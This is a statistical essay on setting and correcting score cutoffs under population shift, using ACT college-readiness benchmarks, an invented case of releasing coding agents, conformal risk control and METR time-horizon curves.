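With a reliability of 0.8 and an average of 70, a system that scores 82 has an expected ability of 79.6. If next year's systems average 65, the expected ability at a score of 82 is only 78.6, because more of the systems with that score got it by luck. A system from the weaker population has to score 83.25 to have an expected ability of 79.6. In general, when the average falls by *D* points, the cutoff rises by *D*(1−*R*)/*R*, where *R* is the reliability. A five-point fall raises the cutoff by 1.25 points when the reliability is 0.8, and by 5 points when it is 0.5.

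This calculation assumes that success depends only on ability, that ability and luck are normally distributed, and that only the average ability changes. The change is then pure covariate shift in ability, because a system of a given ability is as likely to succeed as before. But an analyst who has only scores and outcomes will see conditional shift, because the success rate at a given score changes.

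AI systems tend to improve from one generation to the next, which lowers the correct cutoff. For useful work, the old cutoff becomes slightly too high, and a company that keeps it rejects some systems it should release. For dangerous ability, a given score indicates more ability in a stronger generation, so a developer that keeps its old cutoff accepts more risk than it intended.

For the same reason, a test can measure two groups equally well and still need a different cutoff for each. The cutoffs can also be equal when the test doesn't measure both groups equally well, because differences in measurement and in average ability can offset each other.

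### Differences between groups of students

ACT has measured several of these changes in its own data. It sells the test, so findings that the test is stable deserve more scrutiny than findings that it is not. One of the less flattering studies is Allen's 2016 comparison of student groups, which extends the usual equation with two terms:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × score + *t* × *S* + *g* × *S* × score

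*S* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so the group's intercept is *a* + *t* and its slope is *b* + *g*. The table shows the results for College Algebra. The chances at scores of 22 and 30 follow from the published cutoffs and slopes.

| Students | Score for a 50% chance of a B | Slope | Chance at 22 | Chance at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.2 | 0.204 | 49% | 83% |
| Home language not English | 20.9 | 0.175 | 55% | 83% |
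| Family income of $36,000 or less | 23.0 | 0.190 | 45% | 79% |
| Racial and ethnic minorities, except Asian students | 23.3 | 0.187 | 44% | 78% |
| Students with disabilities | 25.6 | 0.150 | 37% | 66% |

ACT's mathematics benchmark of 22 overpredicts success for students with disabilities, whose chance of a B at that score is about 37%. The gap between their chance and that of all students widens as scores rise, from 2 percentage points at a score of 15 (17% versus 19%) to 17 points at 30. No score gives students with disabilities a 90% chance, since even a perfect 36 gives them only about 83%.

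At low scores, the benchmark instead underpredicts the success of students from homes where English is not the main language, perhaps because the test also measures their English, which then improves at college. Their curve is flatter too, so by a score of 30 they no longer do better than the benchmark predicts. Adjusting each group's cutoff by a fixed number of points would therefore be wrong at most target probabilities.

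Random error in the scores explains very little of this. The older mathematics test had a reliability of 0.93, according to ACT (2026), so a group's cutoff rises by only about 0.08 points for each point its average is lower. To explain the 3.4 extra points for students with disabilities, their average would have to be about 45 points lower, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 36. Something the scores don't capture must also affect their grades. The group also combines students with hearing, visual, motor and learning disabilities, and averaging several different curves produces a flatter one.

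Allen left out scores from tests taken with extended time. About a quarter of the 2015 graduates who reported needing special provisions had only such scores, so his figures may not hold for them. Home language is also an imperfect sign of who is still learning English. Still, his results agree with most earlier research, which also found that first-year grades were overpredicted for students with disabilities and underpredicted for English learners.

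### Differences between colleges

The 50% cutoff varies more between colleges for English Composition than for College Algebra. In English, the median college has a cutoff of 18, a quarter of colleges have one of 16 or lower, and a quarter have one of 20 or higher. The English curve is flat, though, so each point of difference has a small effect on a student's chance of a B. With the average slope, a student who scores 18 has a 57% chance at a college with a cutoff of 16 and a 43% chance at one with a cutoff of 20. In College Algebra, a student who scores 22 has a 55% chance at a college with a cutoff of 21 and a 40% chance at one with a cutoff of 24. This three-point difference in cutoffs changes the student's chance slightly more than the four-point difference in English does. The number of points a cutoff moves can therefore be a misleading measure of how much the move matters.

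Slopes also vary between colleges. In College Algebra, Allen's estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.06 around the average slope of 0.204. A college with a typical 50% cutoff but a slope one standard deviation above average has a 90% cutoff of about 30. With a slope one standard deviation below average, even a perfect score doesn't give a 90% chance of success. Borrowing the national curve is therefore much riskier for a college that targets a high chance of success than for one that uses ACT's 50%.

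### Changes over time

ACT's first benchmarks, from 2005, used students who entered college between 1995 and 2002. The 2013 update used cohorts from 2005 onwards. The English and mathematics benchmarks stayed at 18 and 22, reading rose from 21 to 22, and science fell from 24 to 23. Allen suggests that benchmarks may change because colleges grade differently, because students as a whole perform differently, or because school courses prepare students better or worse for college courses.

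These results suggest that the curves were fairly stable over about a decade, but the evidence is coarse. ACT rounds the cutoffs, so a benchmark can move by a point when the unrounded cutoff barely changes, or stay the same when it changes by most of a point. A difference between the two studies could also partly reflect which colleges took part.

High school grades have been less stable. Another ACT study, *How Has the Predictive Validity of HSGPA and ACT Composite Score* (Sanchez, 2024), compared high school grade point average (HSGPA) with test scores as predictors of the credit hours students earned in their first year of college. It covered 61,110 students at 32 public colleges in one state, where nearly all public high school graduates had taken the ACT. The table shows the predicted hours at two-year colleges for students at three points in the HSGPA distribution.

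| School grades | 2018–2020 cohorts | 2021 and 2022 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 23 | 21 |
| Median | 27 | 25 |
| Upper quartile | 30 | 29 |

Before 2020, a student with median grades was predicted to earn 27 hours. After 2020, a student needed grades about halfway between the median and the upper quartile to get the same prediction. College courses are unlikely to have simply become harder, because students with a given ACT score would then also have earned fewer hours, and the relation between ACT scores and hours hardly changed. A better explanation is that students received higher grades for the same school work, since many schools relaxed their grading during the COVID-19 pandemic.

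The finding suits a company that sells a test, but the same study contains a result that favours grades. Grades alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in hours within colleges, compared with 16% for ACT scores alone and 25% for both together. Grades were the better predictor but the less stable one. A college that refits its curve every year can benefit from their accuracy, while one that plans to keep a cutoff for ten years has more reason to rely on the test.

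Sanchez (2026), in *High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators*, found that average grades rose from 3.22 to 3.40 between the classes of 2014 and 2024 nationwide, while the average ACT Composite fell from about 21.0 to 19.3. These averages cover students who reported their grades, at schools with enough data. He also measured the share of students whose grades were more than one standard deviation above their test scores, relative to their peers. That share fell in the raw data, but rose from about 9% to 28% when he included estimated grades for students who hadn't reported any, a group that grew from 15% to 42%. He checked the estimates against students who had reported their grades, which can't show whether nonreporters with the same background had similar grades. The study supports the idea that grades have changed in meaning, but it has no college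 outcomes, so it doesn't show how far a cutoff based on grades should move.

### Replacing the test

A cutoff can also lose its meaning because the test changes. ACT shortened its test in 2025 without changing its benchmarks, and Wisconsin kept its own cutoffs too, according to the state education department's notice *Enhanced ACT Assessment* (Wisconsin DPI, 2025). Eleventh graders there first took the new test statewide in spring 2026, so their first college grades will not arrive until about the end of 2027.

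In the meantime, the benchmarks depend on a link between the two versions. *Linking* means finding the score on one test that corresponds to a given score on another. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) reserves the word *equating* for tests built to the same content and statistical specifications, whose scores should be interchangeable.

In June 2024, ACT gave 6,882 students at more than 180 test centres either an old form or one of two new ones. It distributed the forms so that the groups were equivalent, which meant that differences in results could be attributed to the forms and not to the students. ACT estimated the difficulty of every question and calculated how many correct answers a student of a given ability should get on each form. It gave totals that corresponded to the same ability the same score on the 1–36 scale.

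A link of this kind should have *population invariance*, which means that it comes out the same whichever group of people the analyst uses to calculate it. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that the link may differ between groups when two tests can't truly be equated. For example, a mathematics test full of long word problems and one made up of bare equations would have different links for strong and weak readers. Their measure of the problem at a score *x* is:

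RMSD(*x*) = √[Σ *w*ⱼ (*e*ⱼ(*x*) − *e*(*x*))²] / σ

Here *e*(*x*) is the equivalent score calculated from everyone, *e*ⱼ(*x*) is the equivalent score calculated from group *j* alone, *w*ⱼ is that group's weight, and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the target test. If a score corresponds to 22 for all students together, 21.5 for one half of them and 22.5 for the other half, and σ is 5.5, the RMSD at that score is 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09. A second measure averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root.

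ACT made a similar comparison for the new forms and for eleven pairs of older forms. All but three of the results for the new forms were within the range of results for the older pairs, so the link between old and new scores seems about as consistent across groups as ACT's usual links. ACT concludes that students and colleges can use old and new scores interchangeably for nearly all purposes, including the benchmarks.

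Scores on the new forms are less precise. With fewer questions, reliability in mathematics fell from 0.93 to 0.88, and the typical error of a score rose from 1.4 points to 1.9. Between 87% and 92% of students would land on the same side of a benchmark if they retook an old form, compared with 83% to 89% on the new ones. The added error should also flatten the success curve slightly. The 50% cutoff in mathematics is close to the average score and would hardly move, but the 90% cutoff would rise by roughly half a point. Even a perfect link between the two scales can't prevent this, because it doesn't make the scores equally precise.

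The chance of success can differ between groups even when the link is population invariant. If the link is accurate for students with disabilities, those who score 22 on the new test have about a 37% chance of a B, the same as those who scored 22 on the old one. So the old benchmark's overprediction carries over to the new test. ACT has relied on simulated scores on the new test for its evidence on college outcomes.

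Changing which subject scores are averaged can also change who meets a cutoff. Eilertson explains in *Unlocking Potential*, an ACT presentation for schools in Arizona, that the Composite, the average of the subject scores, has left out science since September 2025. A student who scores 20 in English, mathematics and reading and 28 in science would have a Composite of 22 under the old rule but 20 under the new one, and so would no longer meet a college's cutoff of 21. ACT calls the two Composites interchangeable as measures of general readiness but acknowledges that a student's two scores may differ.

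An AI developer that replaces an evaluation can get better evidence for linking old scores to new ones than ACT could, because it can run the same systems on both versions without fatigue or practice affecting the second result. It should calculate the link separately for each developer's models. If one developer trained its models on tasks from the old evaluation, their old scores will overstate their ability, and their link will give a different cutoff on the new evaluation than the link for everyone else's models.

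## Can a cutoff be corrected for a new population?

A company can sometimes correct a cutoff for a new population without collecting a new set of outcome data from scratch. Every correction method assumes that some part of the old relationship between scores and outcomes still holds, and the method fails if that part has changed.

Take an invented case. A software company uses coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change programs with little supervision, to do work for its customers. It has records of 200 earlier agents. Each took the same evaluation, scored from 0 to 100, and then did one randomly chosen task for a customer. An engineer judged the work acceptable for 150 of them. The chance of acceptable work at a score of *x* follows this line:

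logit *p* = −4 + 0.08*x*

For a 90% target, the cutoff is 77.5. The intercept and slope have standard errors of 0.80 and 0.012, and their errors have a correlation of −0.97. The delta method gives the cutoff a standard error of 3.1 points and a one-sided 95% upper limit of 82.6. These figures describe the customers in the records, but a new customer with its own code and reviewers now wants to use the agents.

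### Weighting the past cases

If the new agents differ from the old ones only in their mix of scores (covariate shift), the standard remedy is importance weighting. Each past case gets a weight that depends on how common its score is in the two populations:

*w*(*x*) = share of the target population that scores *x* / share of the source population that scores *x*

The analyst then fits the logistic regression so that a case with a weight of 3 counts as three cases. *Stratified Learning* (2021) traces the method to Shimodaira (2000) and warns that weighting can greatly increase variance while it reduces bias.

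The increase in variance is easy to see in the example. Suppose 50 of the 200 earlier agents scored 80 or more, while 80% of the agents now on offer do. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.80/0.25 = 3.2, and each of the others gets 0.20/0.75 = 0.27. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for how much information is left:

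effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 523, so the 200 agents provide as much information as about 77 equally weighted ones. If only ten of the earlier agents had scored 80 or more, each of the ten would have a weight of 16. The effective sample size would then be only about 16, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on those ten results. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also shows formally that very large weights on rare cases make weighted averages unstable.

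The company also has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell new scores from old ones and using its odds that a score is new as the weight. When Tibshirani and colleagues did this with a flexible classifier, it sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of being new, which made the weight infinite, so they kept its probabilities between 1% and 99%. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) also truncates the weights. Truncation keeps the estimate stable but brings back some of the original bias. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a company with a few hundred scores.

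Weighting past cases can't correct for scores that never occurred among them. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states that the old data must cover every region where new cases can fall. If no earlier agent scored above 90, there are no past cases in that range to weight more heavily.

Weighting helps less with setting a cutoff than with estimating an average, even when its assumptions hold. Covariate shift doesn't change the true cutoff, so weighting can help only if the log-odds don't follow a straight line. In that case, it makes the line fit best where most of the new agents score. If most of them score in the fifties, the weighted line may fit worse near 77.5 than the unweighted one. A company that suspects the log-odds aren't linear would do better to fit a more flexible curve near the cutoff, and to use weights to predict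 what share of the new agents will do acceptable work overall.

### Estimating the new success rate from scores alone

In label shift, successes and failures each keep the same distribution of scores, so the company can estimate the new success rate from *unlabelled* data (scores without outcomes).

Of the 150 earlier agents that did acceptable work, 84 (56%) scored 70 or more. Of the 50 that didn't, 7 (14%) did. If a share *q* of the new agents will do acceptable work, the share of them that scores 70 or more should be:

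0.56*q* + 0.14(1 − *q*)

Suppose 98 of 250 new agents (39.2%) score 70 or more. Then *q* is (0.392 − 0.14)/(0.56 − 0.14), or 60%, compared with 75% among the earlier agents. The odds of acceptable work have halved from 3 to 1.5, so the cutoff rises by 0.69/0.08 = 8.7 points, to 86.1.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) generalizes this calculation to any number of outcomes and calls it Black Box Shift Estimation. The analyst tabulates how often a predictor makes each prediction for each true outcome in the old data, then finds the mix of outcomes that would produce its predictions on the new data. Any predictor will work, even a biased or badly calibrated one, as long as it makes its predictions at different rates for different outcomes. If 14% of both the good and the bad agents had scored 70 or more, the calculation would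 divide by zero.

A weak predictor has nearly the same problem, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every sampling error. In the example, allowing for chance variation in all three percentages gives a 95% interval for *q* of about 40% to 80%. The corresponding cutoffs run from 96 down to 74. Using the full distribution of scores, instead of only the share above 70, would narrow this range somewhat. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023), a similar method was least accurate on the smallest samples tested, which had 1,000 cases.

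Label shift is a good assumption for some problems. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives the example of causes of death, which differ between people who die in hospital and people who die at home, although a given disease produces similar symptoms in both places. Label shift isn't plausible if the new customer has stricter reviewers, because some agents that used to count as successes would count as failures, which changes the distribution of scores in both groups.

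### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled data cannot reveal a general conditional shift. Suppose the new customer's reviewers reject any code without tests. The agents take the same evaluation as before and get the same scores, so the scores don't show that more of their work will fail.

Even when the scores change, the change isn't enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred. The share scoring 70 or more fell from 45.5% to 39.2%. This fall has several possible explanations, and each leads to a different cutoff.

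| Explanation | What it assumes | Cutoff for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | chance of acceptable work at each score stays the same | 77.5 |
| Label shift | spread of scores within successes and within failures stays the same | 86.1 |
| Conditional shift of an unknown kind | nothing | any score, or none |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. An analyst who knows the old population and the new inputs perfectly can still work out a classifier's accuracy in the new population only if some assumption about the shift determines how outcomes depend on inputs there. In their example, which resembles the one above, the same unlabelled data imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift, so no single method can be right in both cases. They also propose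 a practical method that estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones on a range of image and text data. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts, and a company can't tell from unlabelled data whether it has one of these shifts.

More unlabelled data would not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct, in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, two populations that require different cutoffs but look identical to anyone with only old outcomes and unlimited new inputs. A rule that is safe for both has to be needlessly cautious for one. Their remedy is an audit with outcomes from the new population.

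*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows the same limit in an experiment with a detector that monitors a prediction model's inputs. When the experimenters changed the proportions of the outcomes, the detector flagged the change wherever the inputs shifted substantially. Swapping the outcome labels without changing the inputs made the model's accuracy fall sharply, but the detector raised no more alarms than when nothing had changed.

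### Predicting the cutoff for an unseen customer

Before the company has any outcomes from the new customer, it can learn from how much its earlier customers differed. A hierarchical model, like the one Allen used for colleges, estimates how widely the customers' intercepts vary. Suppose the intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.4. For a new customer, the error in the line's height at the cutoff then has a variance of 0.061 from the estimated curve plus 0.16 from the differences between customers.

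standard error = √(0.061 + 0.16) / 0.08 = 5.9 points

The one-sided 95% limit is 77.5 + 1.645 × 5.9, or 87.1. The company can be 95% confident that an agent scoring 87.1 has at least a 90% chance of doing acceptable work for this customer. Most of the increase over 82.6 would remain even with thousands more records, unless those records helped explain why customers differ.

This limit assumes that the new customer is like a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. If the earlier customers ran online shops and the new one makes aircraft software, the standard deviation of 0.4 is a poor guide to how much they differ. The 0.4 is also uncertain. With twenty earlier customers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.30 to 0.58, even if the company knew each customer's intercept exactly, and the limit could be anywhere from 85.5 to 90.5. With five customers, the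 interval runs from 0.24 to 1.15, and the limit could be above the top of the scale. The calculation also assumes that all customers have the same slope, but the slopes differed among ACT's colleges.

A company that only wants a 90% chance on average over all the customers it might meet could use a cutoff of about 79. The choice between 79 and 87 depends on whether good results for some customers can make up for poor results for others. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) argue for the stricter approach in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. They trained models to locate a smartphone in a mine from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, repeated the same training many times, and based the decision to deploy on the 5th percentile of the results. One configuration's results varied so much that its average passed easily, but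 its 5th percentile was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. Such low results matter because whoever installs the system gets only one run, just as a new customer has only one intercept.

The company can check its hierarchical model by leaving out one customer at a time and predicting that customer's outcomes from the rest. Leaving out random cases would be too easy a test, because every customer would still be in the data. Platte and colleagues found that, in the mines they studied, the usual random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with tests on new devices and by 0.41 compared with tests on new people, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

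### Adding a local pilot

A few dozen outcomes from the new customer are more useful than any number of unlabelled scores. They are too few to fit a new curve, but enough to correct the intercept of the old one. The analyst keeps the slope and adjusts the intercept until the predicted number of successes matches the observed number.

Suppose an agent that scored 85 tries 60 of the new customer's tasks in a supervised pilot. The curve predicts log-odds of 2.80, or a 94% chance of acceptable work, so about 57 should succeed. Only 48 do, which is 80%, or log-odds of 1.39. Lowering the line by 1.41 to match the pilot exactly raises the cutoff by 1.41/0.08 = 17.7 points, to about 95.

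That correction ignores sampling error in the pilot. The standard error of the pilot's log-odds is about 0.32, or 4 points on the cutoff. With only twenty tasks, the correction would be much less stable. An agent with a true 90% chance of success on each task would succeed at all twenty about 12% of the time, and no finite intercept fits a perfect record.

The hierarchical model provides a way to combine the pilot with the earlier record. Before the pilot, the company expects a shift of about 0 for this customer, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The pilot suggests a shift of −1.41, with a standard error of 0.32. Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

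weight on the pilot = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.61

shift = 0.61 × (−1.41) ≈ −0.86

The cutoff therefore rises by 0.86/0.08 = 10.7 points, to about 88. The agent that scored 85 has an estimated chance of acceptable work of about 87% (log-odds of 1.94), which is below the target. The probability that its true chance is 90% or more is about 16%.

This calculation uses a normal approximation and treats the shared curve as exact. Without the approximation, the shift is −0.79 and the agent's chance is about 88%. Also allowing for errors in the shared curve reduces the chance to about 86%. Neither refinement changes the decision.

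However, if the company's assumptions were right, a result this poor would occur with only about one new customer in a hundred. This customer may therefore be unlike all the earlier ones. If so, the earlier record should get less weight than 39%, and the agent's chance of success is closer to the 80% it achieved in the pilot.

The pilot also involved only one agent. The agent's poor result could be due to the customer or to a weakness that its score failed to capture. The cause doesn't matter for the decision about that agent, but it matters for the customer's next agent, because a cutoff of 88 is right only if the customer was the cause. Spreading the sixty tasks over six agents would give better evidence about the cutoff, though weaker evidence about each agent.

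Keeping the old slope also assumes that it applies to this customer, which a pilot of sixty tasks at one score can't test. If this customer's slope is 0.04 instead of 0.08, a line through the pilot result (80% at a score of 85) reaches 90% only at 105, which is above the maximum possible score. A pilot should therefore use agents that score near the expected cutoff, where an error in the slope has the least effect.

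### A check that needs no curve

The company can also test the agent directly, without the curve. If an agent's true chance of acceptable work is 90%, it succeeds at *n* independent tasks in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 tasks and 4.7% for 29. An agent therefore needs 29 successes in 29 tries before the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent's chance is at least 90%.

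The check is hard to pass because it allows no failures. Allowing one or two requires more tasks but gives good agents a better chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed to claim 90% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 95% passes | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts. The agent in the pilot failed 12 tasks out of 60, so it is far from passing in any row. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would fail 12 or more only about 1.5% of the time.

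Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all 29 tasks concern one program, an agent that understands that program will succeed at most of them, and the company will learn little about the customer's other programs. Repeated testing also weakens the claim. If twenty agents that each have exactly a 90% chance of succeeding at each task take the check, the probability that at least one passes is 62%.

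Making separate claims about several kinds of task requires more data for each kind. Han and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many outcomes an audit needs before it can set a useful threshold for each of several classes, dividing the permitted error among the classes. For ten classes, with the same 90% and 95%, their formula gives a minimum of 57 outcomes per class.

### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

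The same binomial reasoning can be used to choose a cutoff from past outcomes without assuming a logistic curve. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each possible cutoff as a hypothesis to test. One version tests the cutoffs in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails. Because it stops there, it needs no correction for running several tests.

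Suppose the company lists cutoffs of 80 and 70 and wants at most 10% of released agents to do unacceptable work. Of the 50 earlier agents that scored 80 or more, one failed. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing at most one failure would be 3.4%, so the cutoff of 80 passes at the 5% level. Of the 91 that scored 70 or more, seven failed. The chance of seeing at most seven failures at a 10% failure rate is 30%, so the cutoff of 70 does not pass and the company uses 80. If two of the 50 had failed, the first probability would have been 11% and neither cutoff would have passed, so 200 records are barely enough for this method.

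Conformal risk control limits the expected value of a loss instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. For a release decision, the loss can be 1 if the company releases an agent whose work turns out to be unacceptable, and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the lowest cutoff that satisfies:

(number of past losses at the cutoff + 1) / (number of past cases + 1) ≤ permitted rate

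At a cutoff of 70, there are seven failures, and the calculation gives 8/201, or just under 4%. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the next case also being a failure. The company can therefore promise that the chance of releasing a bad agent is at most 4% for the next candidate. In a test on medical images, the loss was the share of a polyp that the software failed to mark. With a permitted rate of 10%, the average loss was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

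The promised 4% is a share of all candidates, including those the company turns away. Among the released agents, 7 of 91 failed, or about 8%. On the fitted curve, an agent that scores exactly 70 has only an 83% chance of doing acceptable work. The failure rate among released agents would be more natural to limit, but it can rise as the cutoff rises, because the number of released agents also changes. The basic method doesn't work for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to cases where removing one record hardly changes the chosen cutoff, and Learn then Test handles such losses directly.

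Neither method corrects a cutoff for a new population. Conformal risk control assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Learn then Test assumes that all the cases are independent draws from one population. Both assumptions fail when an agent works for a new customer with stricter reviewers. The company could treat whole customers as the cases and assume that the next customer is exchangeable with the earlier ones. But then the smallest rate it could promise is 1/(number of customers + 1), which is about 11% with eight customers.

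Under covariate shift, weighting the past cases can relax both assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this for conformal prediction, a related method that gives a range meant to contain the true result in a chosen share of cases. They resampled 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise to create a shift. Ranges that should have contained 90% of the results contained 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The weighted results also varied more from trial to trial, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

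As a safeguard, weighted conformal risk control makes the rule stricter when a new case's score was rare in the past, because the formula includes the new case's weight along with those of the past cases. In the example where only ten earlier agents scored 80 or more, a new agent in that range has a weight of 16, and the past cases have a total weight of 200. The smallest rate the company could promise for the new agent is therefore 16/216, or 7.4%, however well the ten had done.

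Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for arbitrary shifts, the loss can exceed the permitted rate by an amount that grows with the distance between the old and new populations. That distance depends on the outcomes as well as the scores, so a company without local outcomes can't calculate it. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) covers some conditional shifts, but only those with a known structure.

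Standard weighting also assumes that the new population doesn't depend on the old data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Publishing the cutoff can violate this assumption. If suppliers tune their agents to reach a published cutoff of 80, the new scores depend on the old data used to set it. The tuning may also raise scores without improving the agents' work, a conditional shift that no weighting of scores can correct.

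### Monitoring and refitting

Suppose the company finds a better agent, which passes the 29-task check and starts work for the new customer. The customer's programs, the reviewers and the agent's tools will change, so the company has to keep checking.

An organization can monitor scores and other inputs with little effort. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) repeats the label-shift calculation in each period to track a changing success rate without new outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists other warning signs, such as growing uncertainty and more disagreement between models, but stresses that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change without affecting any of them. These signs are a reason to look for problems sooner, but their absence isn't evidence that the cutoff is still valid.

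The company therefore needs to keep collecting outcomes. An engineer could review 30 randomly chosen tasks each month, with a rule that seven or more failures suspend unsupervised work. An agent that still has a 90% success rate will trigger this rule in 2.6% of months, or about once in three years. An agent that has fallen to 80% will trigger it in 39% of months, and one that has fallen to 70% will trigger it in 84% of months. The rule detects a large drop quickly but may take several months to detect a modest one. A lower limit would detect declines sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with a limit of seven, a company running this check for forty customers would get about one false alarm a month.

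After an alarm, the company should re-estimate only the intercept, because estimating the slope takes far more data. One agent's outcomes all occur at the same score, so they can't be used to estimate a slope, and the company's original estimate used 200 agents. The company can estimate a customer's intercept by combining that customer's latest outcomes with the earlier record, as in the pilot. At a 90% success rate, about 70 of the customer's own outcomes carry as much weight as the record from other customers. Using only recent outcomes lets the cutoff adjust faster but makes it less precise. The cutoff's standard error is about 5.4 points with only the latest 60 outcomes and about 2.7 with the latest 240.

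The company should write its rule for refitting before the agent starts work. Otherwise, it could look at the results and refit only when the new cutoff would let a favoured agent through. The rule should list the events that require a new estimate, such as an alarm, a new version of the agent or the evaluation, a change in the agent's tools, or a set date. It should also specify which outcomes count, how to combine them with the old ones, and what happens to agents already at work in the meantime. The target probability should stay the same unless the harm from either of the two mistakes has changed, because lowering the target would hide a decline in the agents' work.

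The records need to include the conditions of each task, since several often change at once. Platte and colleagues retested their models after 34 months without retraining them, using a newer phone and a person whose data the models had not trained on. They could reach only 42 of the original 95 location classes. They attributed part of the decline in performance to the missing locations and to uncertain boundaries between neighbouring ones, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of the new phone from that of time.

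A refit that lowers the cutoff needs particular care, because the company has few outcomes for agents that scored below the current one. The rule could let the cutoff rise as soon as the data support it, but fall only after a supervised trial of agents that score between the proposed cutoff and the current one.

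## What do success curves for AI systems show?

The best-known success curves for AI systems come from METR, a research nonprofit. Each curve covers one AI system, whereas a college's placement curve covers many students. It shows how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, so a cutoff on the curve is a task length.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A system's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. The current test suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

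METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Each system attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

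METR then fits a separate logistic regression for each system, with the logarithm of the human time in place of a score:

log-odds of success = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The usual cutoff formula gives the horizon for any other target probability. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight and draws whole families first when it bootstraps.

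The hours in a horizon measure how hard a task is. People often misread them as the time a system can work on its own, and METR (2026) corrects this mistake in a note on the method's limitations. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of updated results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed at the rest, where trying again would not help.

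### What kind of cutoff a horizon supplies

A company that wants at least an 80% chance of success could let a system work alone on tasks no longer than its 80% horizon and have an engineer supervise longer ones. Each system needs its own limit, set from its own curve.

To apply the limit, the company has to estimate how long each task would take a skilled person who has never seen its code, because METR's professionals also start without knowing the code. If it uses the hours of an engineer who knows the code well, its estimates will be too low, and it will give the AI system some tasks that are too hard.

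A college's cutoff determines who may take a course. The equivalent for AI would be the minimum horizon a system needs before release. To set it, a company would treat the horizon as a score and collect workplace outcomes from many systems with different horizons. METR's curves don't include these outcomes, so a company can't set the cutoff from the curves.

### The arithmetic for one system

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, is far behind current systems but has convenient figures. Its horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, as Ord (2025) reports in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Going from 59 minutes to 15 halves the task length 1.98 times, and the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39, so the slope is:

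*b* = 1.39 / 1.98 ≈ 0.70 per doubling

A 95% chance of success has log-odds of 2.94, so 59 minutes has to be halved 2.94/0.70 = 4.2 times, which limits the task to about 3 minutes. For a 90% chance, the limit is about 7 minutes.

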